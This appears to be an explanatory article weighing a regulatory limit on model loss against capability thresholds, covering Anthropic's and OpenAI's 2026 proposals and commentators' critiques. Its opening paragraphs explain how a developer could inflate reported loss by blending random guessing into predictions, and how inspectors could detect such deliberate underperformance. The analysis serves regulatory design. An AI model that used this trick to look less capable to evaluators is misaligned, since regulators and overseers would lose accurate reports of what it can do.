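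Loss is easier to game than compute. Developers usually want a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one, and they could do this without weakening the model. If a developer blends 5% random guessing into the model's predictions, the loss rises by about 0.05, enough to make a model at 0.70 look like one at 0.75. The most likely token stays the same, and the developer can remove the blend afterwards.

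Inspectors would therefore need the base model's parameters, not just its published outputs. They could then run the model and look for a rescaling of its predictions that lowers the loss. They could test it on text written after training ended, so that the developer couldn't tailor the model to it. Because some text is easier to predict, they would have to compare the model's loss with a reference model's loss on the same sample. If brief further training on similar text lowered the loss unusually quickly, that might reveal that the developer had deliberately made the model worse at the test.

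The parameters could stay on a computer that both sides have secured, as Baker and colleagues suggest for other checks, and the computer would output only the loss or a yes-or-no answer. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the developer went on to use the same checkpoint they tested, for example by re-running parts of the recorded training. A loss limit would also still need compute accounting to look for undeclared runs.

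None of this checking is in place. Microsoft measured its own model, and OpenAI also produced its own figures. The evaluators now working inside AI companies might be able to do this checking if they get enough access, which companies restrict partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about a different safety claim, Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Outsiders had no record of the original start date and no way to see when training actually began.

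### Limits on capability instead

Anthropic prefers thresholds based on what models can do. Its June 2026 proposal for US regulation would initially cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and meet a revenue or research spending test. Anthropic wanted regulators to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with a capability threshold, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

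Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developed this view on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier. To pace the frontier, a law could cap the compute that companies devote to improving capabilities, or block models above a certain capability unless their safeguards keep up. Amodei favours the second option, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A government agency would choose the thresholds, and he proposes no values, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

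Capability thresholds have the advantage over a limit on loss that they include the effects of post-training and can target the dangerous ability directly. But testers have to know which ability to look for, and Pachocki warns that the next important abilities may be ones nobody is testing for. A limit on loss could stop a developer before those abilities appear, but it would also stop developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

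thezvi criticises Anthropic for not naming a specific alternative measure and wants it to publish its own losses. He acknowledges that securities law may have made this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's stock market listing was due to end.

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement. According to UA.News, they propose that a company show it has protected itself against the risks of each capability level before moving up to it. The first consideration would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the closest thing to a "model IQ", and OpenAI promises to publish its results regularly. They don't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

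Amodei also proposes limiting speed directly. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of models, over which 14-day waits would total 84 days.

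With a waiting period, the size of an increment matters again, because the law would have to define "much more capable". At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, the frontier rises by 2 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days. If the rule applied only to models at least 5 points better than the last, a company could release a series of 4-point improvements and never have to wait. Measuring each new model against a fixed earlier one would prevent this, whether the regulator measured capability or loss.
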